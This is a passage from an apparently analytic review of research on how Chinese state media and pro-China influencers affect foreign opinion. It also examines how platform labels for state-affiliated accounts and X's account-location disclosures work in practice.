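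American videos raised preference for the American political model by only 8 percentage points. The team concluded that American messages were less persuasive, but some of the difference arose because the American videos had fewer people to win over. Only 16 per cent of the comparison group preferred China's political model. If the question allowed no neutral answer, the American videos achieved half of the largest possible gain (8 out of 16 points), and the Chinese videos achieved 45 per cent of theirs (38 out of 84 points).

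The group that saw one video of each kind doesn't settle the question either, because two equally persuasive videos would also move opinion from 16 per cent towards the middle. The experiment therefore shows that Chinese state videos can persuade, but it is weaker evidence that they persuade better than American ones.

The Chinese videos worked best in sub-Saharan Africa and Latin America. People in Europe, North America and Oceania were among the least receptive. The Diplomat says that respondents in Australia, Canada, Spain and Britain "collectively preferred" China's models after seeing both sides. That is hard to reconcile with an average of 32 per cent across all 19 countries, and The Diplomat may mean only that these respondents moved towards China. The survey did not include the United States.

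### Pro-China influencers on TikTok

Two members of the same team then studied Americans, and people who praise China without working for a known state outlet. In *Foreign influencer operations*, Incerti, Elkobi and Mattingly (2026) first used ten new TikTok accounts, launched from American cities, to collect about 40,000 videos. The videos came from searches for "#China" in February 2025 and from following up the accounts they found. They classified 204 accounts as pro-China influencers because they portrayed China favourably and at least three of their ten most recent videos were about the country.

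The definition is based on what the accounts posted, and the researchers had no evidence of who had paid for the posts. An influencer can have a commercial reason to praise China without dealing with the Chinese state. The researchers estimated that accounts eligible for payments from TikTok earned a median of $400 to $800 a month, and the most successful between $62,000 and $125,000. Some of the 204 may be like the vlogger whose trip a government paid for, but others may just be interested in subjects such as high-speed trains. The word "operations" in the paper's title is therefore stronger than its data support.

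About 10 per cent of the sample's 3,321 influencer videos (some 330) had at least 2.5 million views, compared with 5 per cent of the 316 videos from state media (some 16). The view counts are worldwide, so they don't show how many Americans watched. Incerti and colleagues add that even the influencers appeared rarely in feeds compared with non-political videos on TikTok.

About 8,600 Americans spent four minutes using a working copy of the TikTok app built for the experiment. A fifth of them were assigned to watch every video in full, and the rest could skip videos. Within each group, some people received videos by pro-China influencers, some received videos from Chinese state media, and a comparison group saw only nature or entertainment videos. In the group that could skip, the influencer and state media videos were mixed with ordinary ones, so people could watch something else instead.

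The main outcome was how favourably people viewed China, on a four-point scale from "very unfavorable" to "very favorable". Among those free to skip, the influencers raised the average by 0.21 points and state media lowered it by 0.09. The effects were similar among people who had to watch (+0.17 and −0.09), but that group was too small to be confident about the state media figure. Influencers also improved views of China's economy by 0.23 standard deviations, its political system by 0.15 and its culture by 0.13. State media had no clear effect on any of the three among people who could skip.

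The researchers also estimated the effect of each additional minute of viewing at +0.1 points for influencers and −0.05 for state media. Dividing the total effects by these figures suggests that people in both groups spent about two of their four minutes on the Chinese material. The estimates are averages over a short session. At 0.1 points a minute, an hour of viewing would add six points to a three-point-wide scale, so the estimates can't be extended that far.

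Neither kind of video changed how many people followed a link to sign an Amnesty International petition commemorating the Tiananmen killings of 1989 and condemning the Chinese government. Incerti and colleagues had predicted this in their preregistered plan. Someone can think better of Chinese electric cars and still condemn the killings. The experiment therefore provides no evidence of a change in political behaviour.

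Influencers held people's attention no better than state media, contrary to what the researchers had expected. Participants watched on average 28 per cent of each influencer video and 27 per cent of each state media one, compared with 20 per cent for clips from popular entertainment accounts. People under 30 watched less of the Chinese material than older people did. People watched the state media videos and liked China less afterwards, so the videos' failure was not caused by everyone scrolling past them. Viewers also reported feeling more upset than the comparison group.

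Incerti and colleagues tried to identify which videos were responsible for the effects. The influencer videos with the largest positive estimates included one on why China supposedly has no homelessness, a travel guide to Chengdu and a clip of a family electric car. Chinese influencers were about as effective as American and European ones. The state media videos listed as most damaging included Chinese troops marching in Moscow and official responses to American tariffs.

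The video at the top of that second list, however, showed a Chinese policeman trying to control monkeys on a country road. It is hard to see how that would turn anyone against China. Each participant saw several videos, so the estimate for any one of them also reflects the effect of the others. The researchers acknowledge this problem, and the monkey video's ranking is a good reason to take it seriously.

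The experiment can't separate the effect of who is speaking from the effect of what they say, because influencers mostly showed attractive cities and technology, while state media also criticised the United States and displayed military power. Having an influencer and a state broadcaster present the same script could separate the two. The Merced dissertation came closer to this by using tweets by Li Ziqi, a popular creator of videos about Chinese country life. Her posts improved Americans' general view of China, and an endorsement from the Sichuan provincial government made no significant difference. That suggests the content matters a good deal, at least when it is about culture.

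### Two weeks with a Taiwanese newspaper

All these participants saw a few posts or videos and answered questions almost at once. *How the Pro-Beijing Media Influences Voters* (Kao, 2026) tested longer exposure by inviting some voters to read political news from the China Times every day in the two weeks before Taiwan's election of January 2020. The China Times is a familiar Taiwanese newspaper whose owner has large business interests in mainland China. Journalists have reported that it receives subsidies and editorial instructions from Beijing. Its articles are in Chinese, so the study serves here as a contrast with English-language messages.

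Kao put the articles on a special website, sent daily reminders and offered about $5 to people who averaged three minutes a day. Some of the others got a website with the newspaper's entertainment news, and the rest got no website. Regular readers of the newspaper did not take part in the experiment itself. Of the 2,077 people who answered the first survey, 949 completed the second, on the day after the election.

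The political news raised the share of people switching to Han Kuo-yu, the candidate Beijing preferred, by 12.2 percentage points (95 per cent interval 6.0 to 18.3), or about 0.28 standard deviations. Opinions of China improved by 0.21 standard deviations. Kao also used a survey technique that conceals individual answers to sensitive questions, and found no sign that participants had lied about their votes.

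The averages combine opposite reactions. The articles increased support for Han among people with no party loyalty and supporters of the parties friendlier to China, many of whom were still undecided because he was an unusual candidate. They won him no votes among supporters of the parties most sceptical of China, and there is some evidence that those readers came to like both Han and China less. People who paid little attention to politics changed their views the most.

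The 12.2-point result probably exaggerates the effect the website would have on voters in general. About half of the people offered a website ever visited it, and 88.5 per cent of those visitors completed the second survey, compared with only about 46 per cent of all participants. These figures imply that nearly everyone in the website groups who finished the study had used the site. The result therefore describes people willing to read the news they were offered and includes very few who ignored it.

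Kao checked for this by assuming that the articles had no effect on anyone who dropped out. The estimates shrank but remained statistically significant. Scaled down proportionally, the effect on votes would be 5 to 6 points, which is still large for two weeks of reading.

Repeated exposure to American creators has also changed political attitudes. Chmel, Kim and Marshall (2025), in *How social media creators shape mass politics*, encouraged Americans aged 18 to 45 to follow five progressive creators for five months around the 2024 election, and Incerti and colleagues describe the effects as substantial. Those creators discussed their own country's politics, so the study is weak evidence of how Americans would respond to five months of videos praising China.

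### Why the results differ

The experiments asked different questions on different scales, so the effects in this table are not a league table of persuasiveness.

| Experiment | Participants | Message | Comparison | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| India, 2020 | 4,677 Indians | Five tweets by Chinese diplomats | Five entertainment tweets | Friendly: about +0.1 standard deviations. Hostile: none before the border clash, some backlash after it |
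| Zhou and colleagues | Over 6,000 people in Japan, South Korea and Taiwan | Five aggressive posts | Five neutral posts about China | Modest declines in opinions of China |
| Mattingly and colleagues | 6,276 people in 19 countries | Two Chinese government videos | Two nature videos | Preference for China's political model up from 16% to 54% |
| Incerti and colleagues | About 8,600 Americans | Four minutes on a copy of TikTok | Nature or entertainment videos | Influencers +0.21, state media −0.09 on a four-point scale, with free choice |
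| Kao | 949 Taiwanese voters | Two weeks of China Times political news | Entertainment news or no website | Shift to Han up by 12.2 points |

Tone explains some of the differences in results. Messages about aid, growth and pleasant cities helped China's image in India, in the 19 countries and on TikTok, but attacks on the United States never clearly did. Tone may also help explain why Chinese state media succeeded in one study and failed in another. The 19-country videos promoted China's political and economic systems, while the TikTok sample weighted videos by views and included foreign ministry statements and clips of protests against Trump.

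The audience and its starting opinion probably matter as much. When Chinese officials criticise American tariffs, an American hears an attack on their own country, but a Kenyan or a Peruvian does not. Kao found both persuasion and signs of backlash within one electorate, depending on what people thought of China beforehand. But prior opinion can't be the whole explanation, because the friendly tweets improved the views of Indians, who had been among the most pessimistic of 34 nationalities about China's economic rise. The tweets had this effect even in the week of a deadly clash.

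On the copy of TikTok, the results were nearly the same whether or not participants could skip videos. But even those who could skip had agreed to spend four minutes on an app where Chinese videos kept appearing, and outside an experiment people can avoid such videos. Incerti and colleagues cite earlier work which found that few people chose to watch the state broadcaster CGTN, that those who did already liked China, and that the people it persuaded most were the least likely to choose it. If so, an experiment that makes people watch CGTN will overstate its effect on the public.

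This helps explain why the experiments found effects when studies of Russian accounts in 2016 did not, since the Russian tweets went mostly to people who already agreed with them. The studies also measured different outcomes, and it is easier to improve someone's vague impression of Chengdu than to change how a partisan votes.

Nobody has established how long most of these effects last. The surveys in India, in the 19 countries and on the copy of TikTok measured opinions within minutes. Kao's final survey came a day after the reading period ended, late enough to record a vote but too early to show whether opinions of China stayed higher.

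### From effect per viewer to average effect

A message can persuade nearly everyone who sees it and still hardly change a country's opinion. The basic sum is:

average effect = share of people reached × effect on each person reached

Suppose, for illustration, that one American TikTok user in ten watches two minutes of pro-China influencers in a given month. About 37 per cent of Americans use TikTok, so the videos reach 3.7 per cent of the population. If each minute adds 0.1 points, as in the experiment, the average opinion of China rises by 0.037 × 2 × 0.1 = 0.0074 points on the four-point scale. That is equivalent to seven or eight people in every thousand moving up one step, for example from "somewhat unfavorable" to "somewhat favorable". An ordinary opinion poll could not detect a change that small.

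The calculation assumes that real viewers respond like the participants and that the effect lasts until someone measures it. The first assumption is doubtful, because people who keep watching such videos may already like China. However, reaching the same people every month might build up a larger effect, or they might tire of the campaign.

Kao made this kind of calculation for the Taiwanese election, and the result depends heavily on the estimate of reach. The China Times website received 28.25 million visits a month, 14.48 per cent of them through social media or other sites. Kao counted half a month of these visits as 2.05 million people who had come across the paper by chance. Kao then multiplied that number by turnout (74.9 per cent) and by the share of readers persuaded in the experiment (15.9 per cent) to get about 244,000 votes, or 1.7 percentage points of Han's share.

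This estimate is almost certainly too high. It counts each visit as a different person, and if the average visitor came five times, the effect falls to about 0.3 points. The 15.9 per cent comes from people who read the site for at least a minute a day for two weeks, but the calculation applies it to visitors who may have clicked on only one article. The traffic figures date from the winter of 2024–25, five years after the election. Han lost by more than 18 points, so even the larger effect would not have changed the winner.

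### Fake popularity

These experiments tested the effects of a message's content and source, but not the effects of retweets and admiring replies like those that fake accounts gave China's ambassador in London. No published experiment appears to have randomly varied the like count, the retweets or the presence of replies from fake accounts on a real post by a diplomat or a state outlet.

The nearest evidence concerns comments planted under news stories. In *The biasing effects of political astroturfing comments on public opinion perceptions*, Zerback and Töpfl studied comments that faked grassroots support, on subjects including Syria and the manipulation of the 2016 US election. A few such comments were enough to change what readers thought the public believed. Of three kinds of advance warning, only one protected readers, and its effect soon faded.

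In *The disconcerting potential of online disinformation*, Zerback, Töpfl and Knöpfle (2021) tested whether pro-Russian comments affect readers' own opinions, rather than their beliefs about how many other people support Russia. They showed the comments to 2,353 people and measured their opinions and how certain they were of them. A comment contains an argument as well as a sign of support, so someone who changes their mind after reading it may have responded to the argument. Showing people only a number of likes is a better test of whether apparent support changes opinions.

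Two experiments have varied engagement counts, such as likes and retweets, on material that did not come from a state. Conzo and colleagues (2023) found that likes and retweets shifted active social media users' views on policy by about 0.12 standard deviations, slightly more than the effect of the friendly Chinese tweets in India. The effect was concentrated among the minority who could answer a question correctly about what they had been shown, so most people may not have noticed the counts.

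*AI Credibility Signals Outrank Institutions and Engagement in Shaping News Perception* (2025) describes an experiment in which 1,000 people each rated 21 political headlines, shown with a randomly chosen level of engagement (none, low, medium or high). Some also saw a credibility assessment from ChatGPT or a label showing the outlet's political leaning. The ChatGPT assessments had more influence than the engagement figures. Neither study shows how people react to a popular-looking post from a foreign embassy, a source they may already distrust.

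An experiment on state posts would need to use realistic retweet counts. The ambassador and the embassy in London averaged about 15 retweets per tweet, and would have averaged about 8 without the 62 fake accounts. Few readers would notice the difference. An experiment that compared a tweet with 10 retweets to one with 10,000 might find an effect, but it would be weak evidence of what that network achieved. Fake replies would be better to test, because the network wrote a fifth of the replies the ambassador received, and anyone who opened the conversation could have read them.

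Researchers could run such a test on a copy of a platform, like the one Incerti and colleagues used. They would show everyone the same ambassador's post and vary only the engagement counts and replies beneath it. That would show whether fake support changes what readers think of the ambassador or his message. Testing whether extra retweets also bring a post more readers would require the platform's cooperation or its internal data, because a copied app does not contain the real ranking system.

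## Labels on state-affiliated accounts

Platforms label state-affiliated accounts so that readers can tell when a government is speaking. In a survey reported in *State media tagging does not affect perceived tweet accuracy* (Betzer, Booth and colleagues, 2025), only 12.6 per cent of Americans said they had heard of Global Times, one of China's state newspapers. About as many (12.3 per cent) claimed to know The Centennial, a news outlet the researchers had invented. Some platforms also show labelled accounts to fewer people, which makes it hard to know whether a change in an account's popularity comes from the label or from the reduced reach.

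### Who gets a label

YouTube started labelling state media in February 2018, Facebook in June 2020, Twitter (now X) in August 2020 and TikTok in 2022. YouTube's label identifies outlets that a government funds "in whole or in part". Meta instead labels outlets if a government controls what they publish. It does this on Facebook and Instagram and, since August 2023, on Threads. X has had no label for state media since April 2023.

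TikTok also checks whether a government controls an outlet. According to *TikTok's state-affiliated media policy* (Erlich, 2023), the company looks at the outlet's leadership, its editorial safeguards and how it has covered issues that matter to the government. Outlets can appeal. The label appears on both the account and its videos, and labelled outlets can't advertise abroad. In May 2024, TikTok announced that it would also limit their reach (Newsday, 2024). State media accounts that try to reach people in other countries about current affairs no longer appear in the For You feed, where most people watch videos. The rule may help China's image, since Chinese state media videos lowered Americans' opinion of China in the experiment on a copy of TikTok.

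A label based only on state funding doesn't show whether the state controls an outlet's editorial decisions. Dragomir (2026), in *Independent by Exception*, classified 588 state and public media outlets and found that 95 were editorially independent.

In April 2023, Twitter labelled the American broadcaster NPR "US state-affiliated media". Nieman Lab's *NPR says it won’t tweet from @NPR* (2023) pointed out that this put NPR in the same category as RT and People's Daily. NPR, which received some federal money but made its own editorial decisions, stopped tweeting. Twitter then changed the label to "government-funded". It gave the same label to the BBC, which objected that British households pay for it through a licence fee. On 21 April, Twitter dropped all these labels, including the ones on RT and Xinhua.

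A test of control can be hard to apply too, because a government can control a newspaper it doesn't own. Before Hungary's 2026 election, TikTok labelled many outlets close to the governing party, Fidesz, as "Hungarian state-controlled media". Daily News Hungary's *TikTok now warns users of Hungarian government-related content* lists newspapers, tabloids and a lifestyle magazine among them, but notes that TikTok had not labelled the news programme of TV2, a channel that openly supported Fidesz. Labels can also go out of date quickly. After Hungary's change of government, Dragomir's survey dropped nine Hungarian entries, eight of them private outlets it had classed as captured.

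Platforms have also failed to label many accounts that met their own criteria. In early 2021, Twitter had labelled only 14 per cent of China's diplomatic accounts. Fortune (2023) reported that the Alliance for Securing Democracy had found nearly 80 TikTok accounts run by Russian state outlets or people linked to them, and that more than a third had no label. Labels can also be missing when other people share the material. The Center for Countering Digital Hate's *Kremlin-funded media is spreading Ukraine disinformation* found no label on 91 per cent of 1,304 Facebook posts containing popular articles from Russian state outlets, although Facebook labelled most of the outlets' own Pages.

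### Do readers notice?

In May 2022, Betzer and colleagues tested Twitter's label as it appeared on the site, in small grey text under the account's name. They showed 2,555 Americans 16 tweets. Six were attributed to Global Times, and three of those six were false. One group saw the six tweets labelled as Chinese state media, one as Serbian state media and one as state media from an unnamed country. A fourth group saw fact-check labels on the false tweets, and a fifth saw no labels. Everyone rated the accuracy of each claim from 1 to 4.

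People who saw no labels gave the false Global Times claims an average belief rating of 1.92, compared with 1.96 for people who saw any of the three state media labels and 1.73 for those who saw fact-checks. The researchers had preregistered a prediction that the state media labels would reduce belief. The 95 per cent interval for the labels' combined effect ran from −0.03 to +0.09 points, so any reduction was probably tiny. The labels didn't reduce trust in Global Times either.

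Most participants seem to have missed the labels. Between 15 and 31 per cent of those shown a state media label correctly recalled it, compared with 52 per cent of those shown a fact-check, which was larger, blue and directly below the tweet. The lowest figure, for the Chinese label, is less reliable because the researchers accidentally left one tweet unlabelled and put a fact-check on another. Inattention alone does not explain the low recall, since 84 per cent of participants could pick out a tweet they had seen from a list.

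Some people may also have taken the label as a recommendation. A third of the participants had said beforehand that they had at least moderate confidence in state-affiliated media. Among them, the Chinese and Serbian labels raised belief in the false claims by about 0.12 points. The researchers had not planned this analysis, so it needs repeating.

Comparing state media labels with fact-checks is a little unfair. A fact-check identifies a claim as false, whereas a state media label identifies only the source, and readers have to decide what that implies, since Global Times also publishes true stories. A label could still be useful if people learned from it who was speaking, even if they went on believing the claim. But Twitter's label seems to have failed at that too, because so few people remembered it.

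Earlier experiments were more encouraging. In *State media warning labels can counteract the effects of foreign disinformation*, Nassetta and Gross (2020) showed Americans RT videos with and without YouTube's label. In their second experiment, with 1,275 people, the video accused elite media of inventing stories about Russian interference. Those who watched it without a label trusted mainstream news about 5 per cent less than people who watched a birdwatching video. With YouTube's label below the video, the loss of trust was smaller. When the researchers put the same words on screen for ten seconds before and after the video, they detected no loss.

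| Label | Share who recalled a label | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Twitter's grey text under the account name | 15–31% | No measurable effect on belief in false claims |
| YouTube's blue box under the video | 51% | Smaller loss of trust in mainstream news |
| The same words on screen before and after the video | 71% | No detectable loss of trust |
| Fact-check below a tweet | 52% | Belief in false claims down by 0.19 points |

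This evidence that the labels protected viewers is weaker than it looks. Nassetta and Gross compared each group with the birdwatchers and found that the drop in trust was statistically significant without a label (p < 0.05) and just short of significance with YouTube's (p = 0.08). Those results are too close together to show that the label made a difference. Nassetta and Gross have better evidence that a prominent label informs people. After watching the video, 64 per cent of those who saw the words on screen knew that RT was state-funded, compared with 51 per cent of those who saw YouTube's label.

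Visibility is also the best explanation for why the studies disagree. Betzer and colleagues note that Arnold and colleagues, who did find an effect, used a red alert symbol below the tweet, much harder to miss than Twitter's grey text. Both earlier studies concerned Russian outlets and elections, so Russia's reputation may also have contributed to the effect. But The Jerusalem Post's *Labeling Facebook accounts as state media results in reduced engagement* reports that in a later experiment with 1,200 American Facebook users, labels made people less likely to believe or share Chinese and Russian posts, provided they noticed the label.

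That last condition is a weakness, because noticing the label was not randomly assigned. Sceptical readers may be more likely both to look for the source and to doubt the post. A better test would show everyone the same Chinese or Russian post and randomly vary the size and position of the label.

### What happened when Twitter dropped its labels

In August 2020, Twitter began labelling state-affiliated accounts and promised not to recommend them. Liang, Zhu and Li found that people then shared less Chinese state media on Twitter, but the decline can't be attributed to the labels alone because Twitter made both changes at once.

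In 2023, Twitter lifted its limits on the reach of state-affiliated accounts about three weeks before it removed their labels. DFRLab's *State-controlled media experience sudden Twitter gains after unannounced platform policy change* (2023) estimates that the limits ended around 29 March. Several accounts belonging to RT, CGTN and Iran's PressTV had been losing followers for months and began gaining them within days of each other. On 6 April, Twitter deleted its promise not to recommend such accounts. The labels stayed until about 21 April, so their removal can't explain growth that began earlier.

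The gains in followers were uneven and sometimes small. RT's Arabic account, its most followed, had about 0.2 per cent more followers in late April than on 1 January. CGTN's main account and several others kept losing followers. DFRLab could not work out why only some accounts benefited.

Counts of views and engagement give larger numbers. *Changes at Elon Musk’s Twitter have supercharged views* (Klepper, 2023) reports that Reset, a London non-profit, found Russian state media were getting 33 per cent more views than a few weeks earlier. The article puts the increase at more than 125,000 views per post, which would mean that the average post had already been getting nearly 380,000. That seems far too high for routine news posts, so the percentage is probably more reliable.

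*X's Unchecked Propaganda* (Sadeghi, Brewster and Wang, 2023) compared likes and reposts for 12 English-language accounts of Russian, Chinese and Iranian state media in the 90 days before and the 90 days after the labels disappeared. The total rose 70 per cent, from 2.93 million to 4.98 million, while the number of posts hardly changed. RT nearly doubled its total and accounted for more than half of the increase, but the other 11 accounts still gained about 52 per cent.

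Sadeghi and colleagues presented this as the result of removing the labels, but their own report describes several other changes:

- Twitter had started recommending state media to users again.
- Nine of the 12 accounts had a paid subscription, which brought higher placement in conversations.
- According to Elon Musk, accounts that did not pay were no longer eligible for recommendation in the For You feed, which left subscribers with less competition.

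News events may also have raised engagement. Russia had an armed mutiny in June, and one of PressTV's most popular posts mocked President Macron over the protests in France that summer. Sadeghi and colleagues didn't compare the state outlets with other news accounts, so they couldn't tell how much engagement would have risen anyway.

Twitter's new recommendations are a more likely cause of the growth than the removal of the labels, since readers had seldom noticed the labels and the growth began before Twitter removed them. Margarita Simonyan, RT's editor-in-chief, thanked Musk, saying "Now you can even find me in a search". A platform that wants to limit state media's audience can probably achieve more by not recommending state accounts than by labelling them in small grey text, though doing so also gives the platform more power over what people read.

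### Country labels on X

In November 2025, X began showing where accounts are based. The "About this account" page gives a country or region, which X infers mainly from internet addresses. It also lists username changes and, for many accounts, the app store through which the user connected. Users can choose to show a region instead of a country but apparently can't hide their location. Human Rights Watch warned in *X's Location Disclosure Undermines User Safety* (2025) that the disclosure could endanger journalists and activists who had fled abroad.

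The new page immediately showed foreign locations for some popular American-themed accounts. Michigan Public's *X's new location feature sparks controversy, but is the data reliable?* (2025), an NPR story, reported that X placed @American in Pakistan, @MAGANationX ("Patriot Voice for We The People") in Eastern Europe, and an Ivanka Trump fan account with nearly a million followers in Nigeria. X suspended @American and the fan account without making clear which rules they had broken.

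X got some locations wrong, placing the American author Hank Green in Japan and three NBC journalists in places they had recently visited. VPNs can also cause errors, and X warns users when it suspects that an account is using one. According to Social Media Today, Nikita Bier of X said that an older database had produced errors and that X showed the wrong country of creation for some old accounts.

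The account details that X displays are easy to misread even when they are accurate. A phone's app store, for example, may reflect where its owner used to live. The Israeli government denounced "fake 'Gazan' accounts", apparently including one that X showed as connected through the British app store. Its owner posted a video of himself among tents and said he had left Gaza only once, to study in London.

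Money is a more likely motive than propaganda for most of the accounts posing as Americans. DiResta and Linvill told NPR that people abroad can earn more by appearing American, and that political anger attracts clicks. Fortune (2025) found no evidence linking the newly exposed accounts to foreign states.

Chuai, Renault and colleagues (2026), in *Location transparency reduces activity by accounts misrepresenting their location on X*, compared 4,100 accounts whose American location X confirmed with 4,100 politically engaged accounts that had claimed to be in the United States but that X placed elsewhere. Before the change, the mismatched accounts had posted more about cryptocurrency and more scams and misleading claims, but they were less abusive and leaned no further left or right. This pattern looks at least as consistent with fraud as with foreign political influence.

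After X revealed their locations, the mismatched accounts posted and replied 13.1 per cent less than they would have if they had followed the other accounts' trend. The fall was 29.2 per cent for accounts in Africa and 24.4 per cent for those in Asia, while the activity of accounts in Europe hardly changed. Chuai and colleagues suggest that the African and Asian accounts were more often lying, because Americans who move abroad are more likely to go to Europe or Canada. That is plausible, but an honest user who had moved back to Lagos might also post less after strangers called the account a fake.

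The average number of reposts and replies per post stayed about the same, perhaps because readers have to open an account's profile to see its country. Much of the audience may never have seen the information, as with Twitter's grey labels.

An account's foreign location is not evidence of state control, because students, emigrants and scammers also live abroad. It is not evidence of coordination either, since thousands of Nigerians could each decide to run a pro-Trump account to make money.

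A domestic location doesn't rule out foreign state influence either. The influencers in Israel's "Esther Project" could be Americans living in America, and X could correctly list a Chinese ambassador's account as based in London. Only one of the mismatched accounts that Chuai and colleagues studied had the label "Russian Federation", but Russian operators can disguise their location, as those using Meliorator did.

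The country page is most useful for accounts that investigators already suspect. Linvill and his colleagues had long thought that the Iranian government controlled a group of accounts posing as Britons and commenting on Scottish independence. When Linvill looked one up, X showed that it had connected through an Iranian Android app. That strengthens the case that the operator is Iranian, but the link to the government still depends on the earlier evidence.
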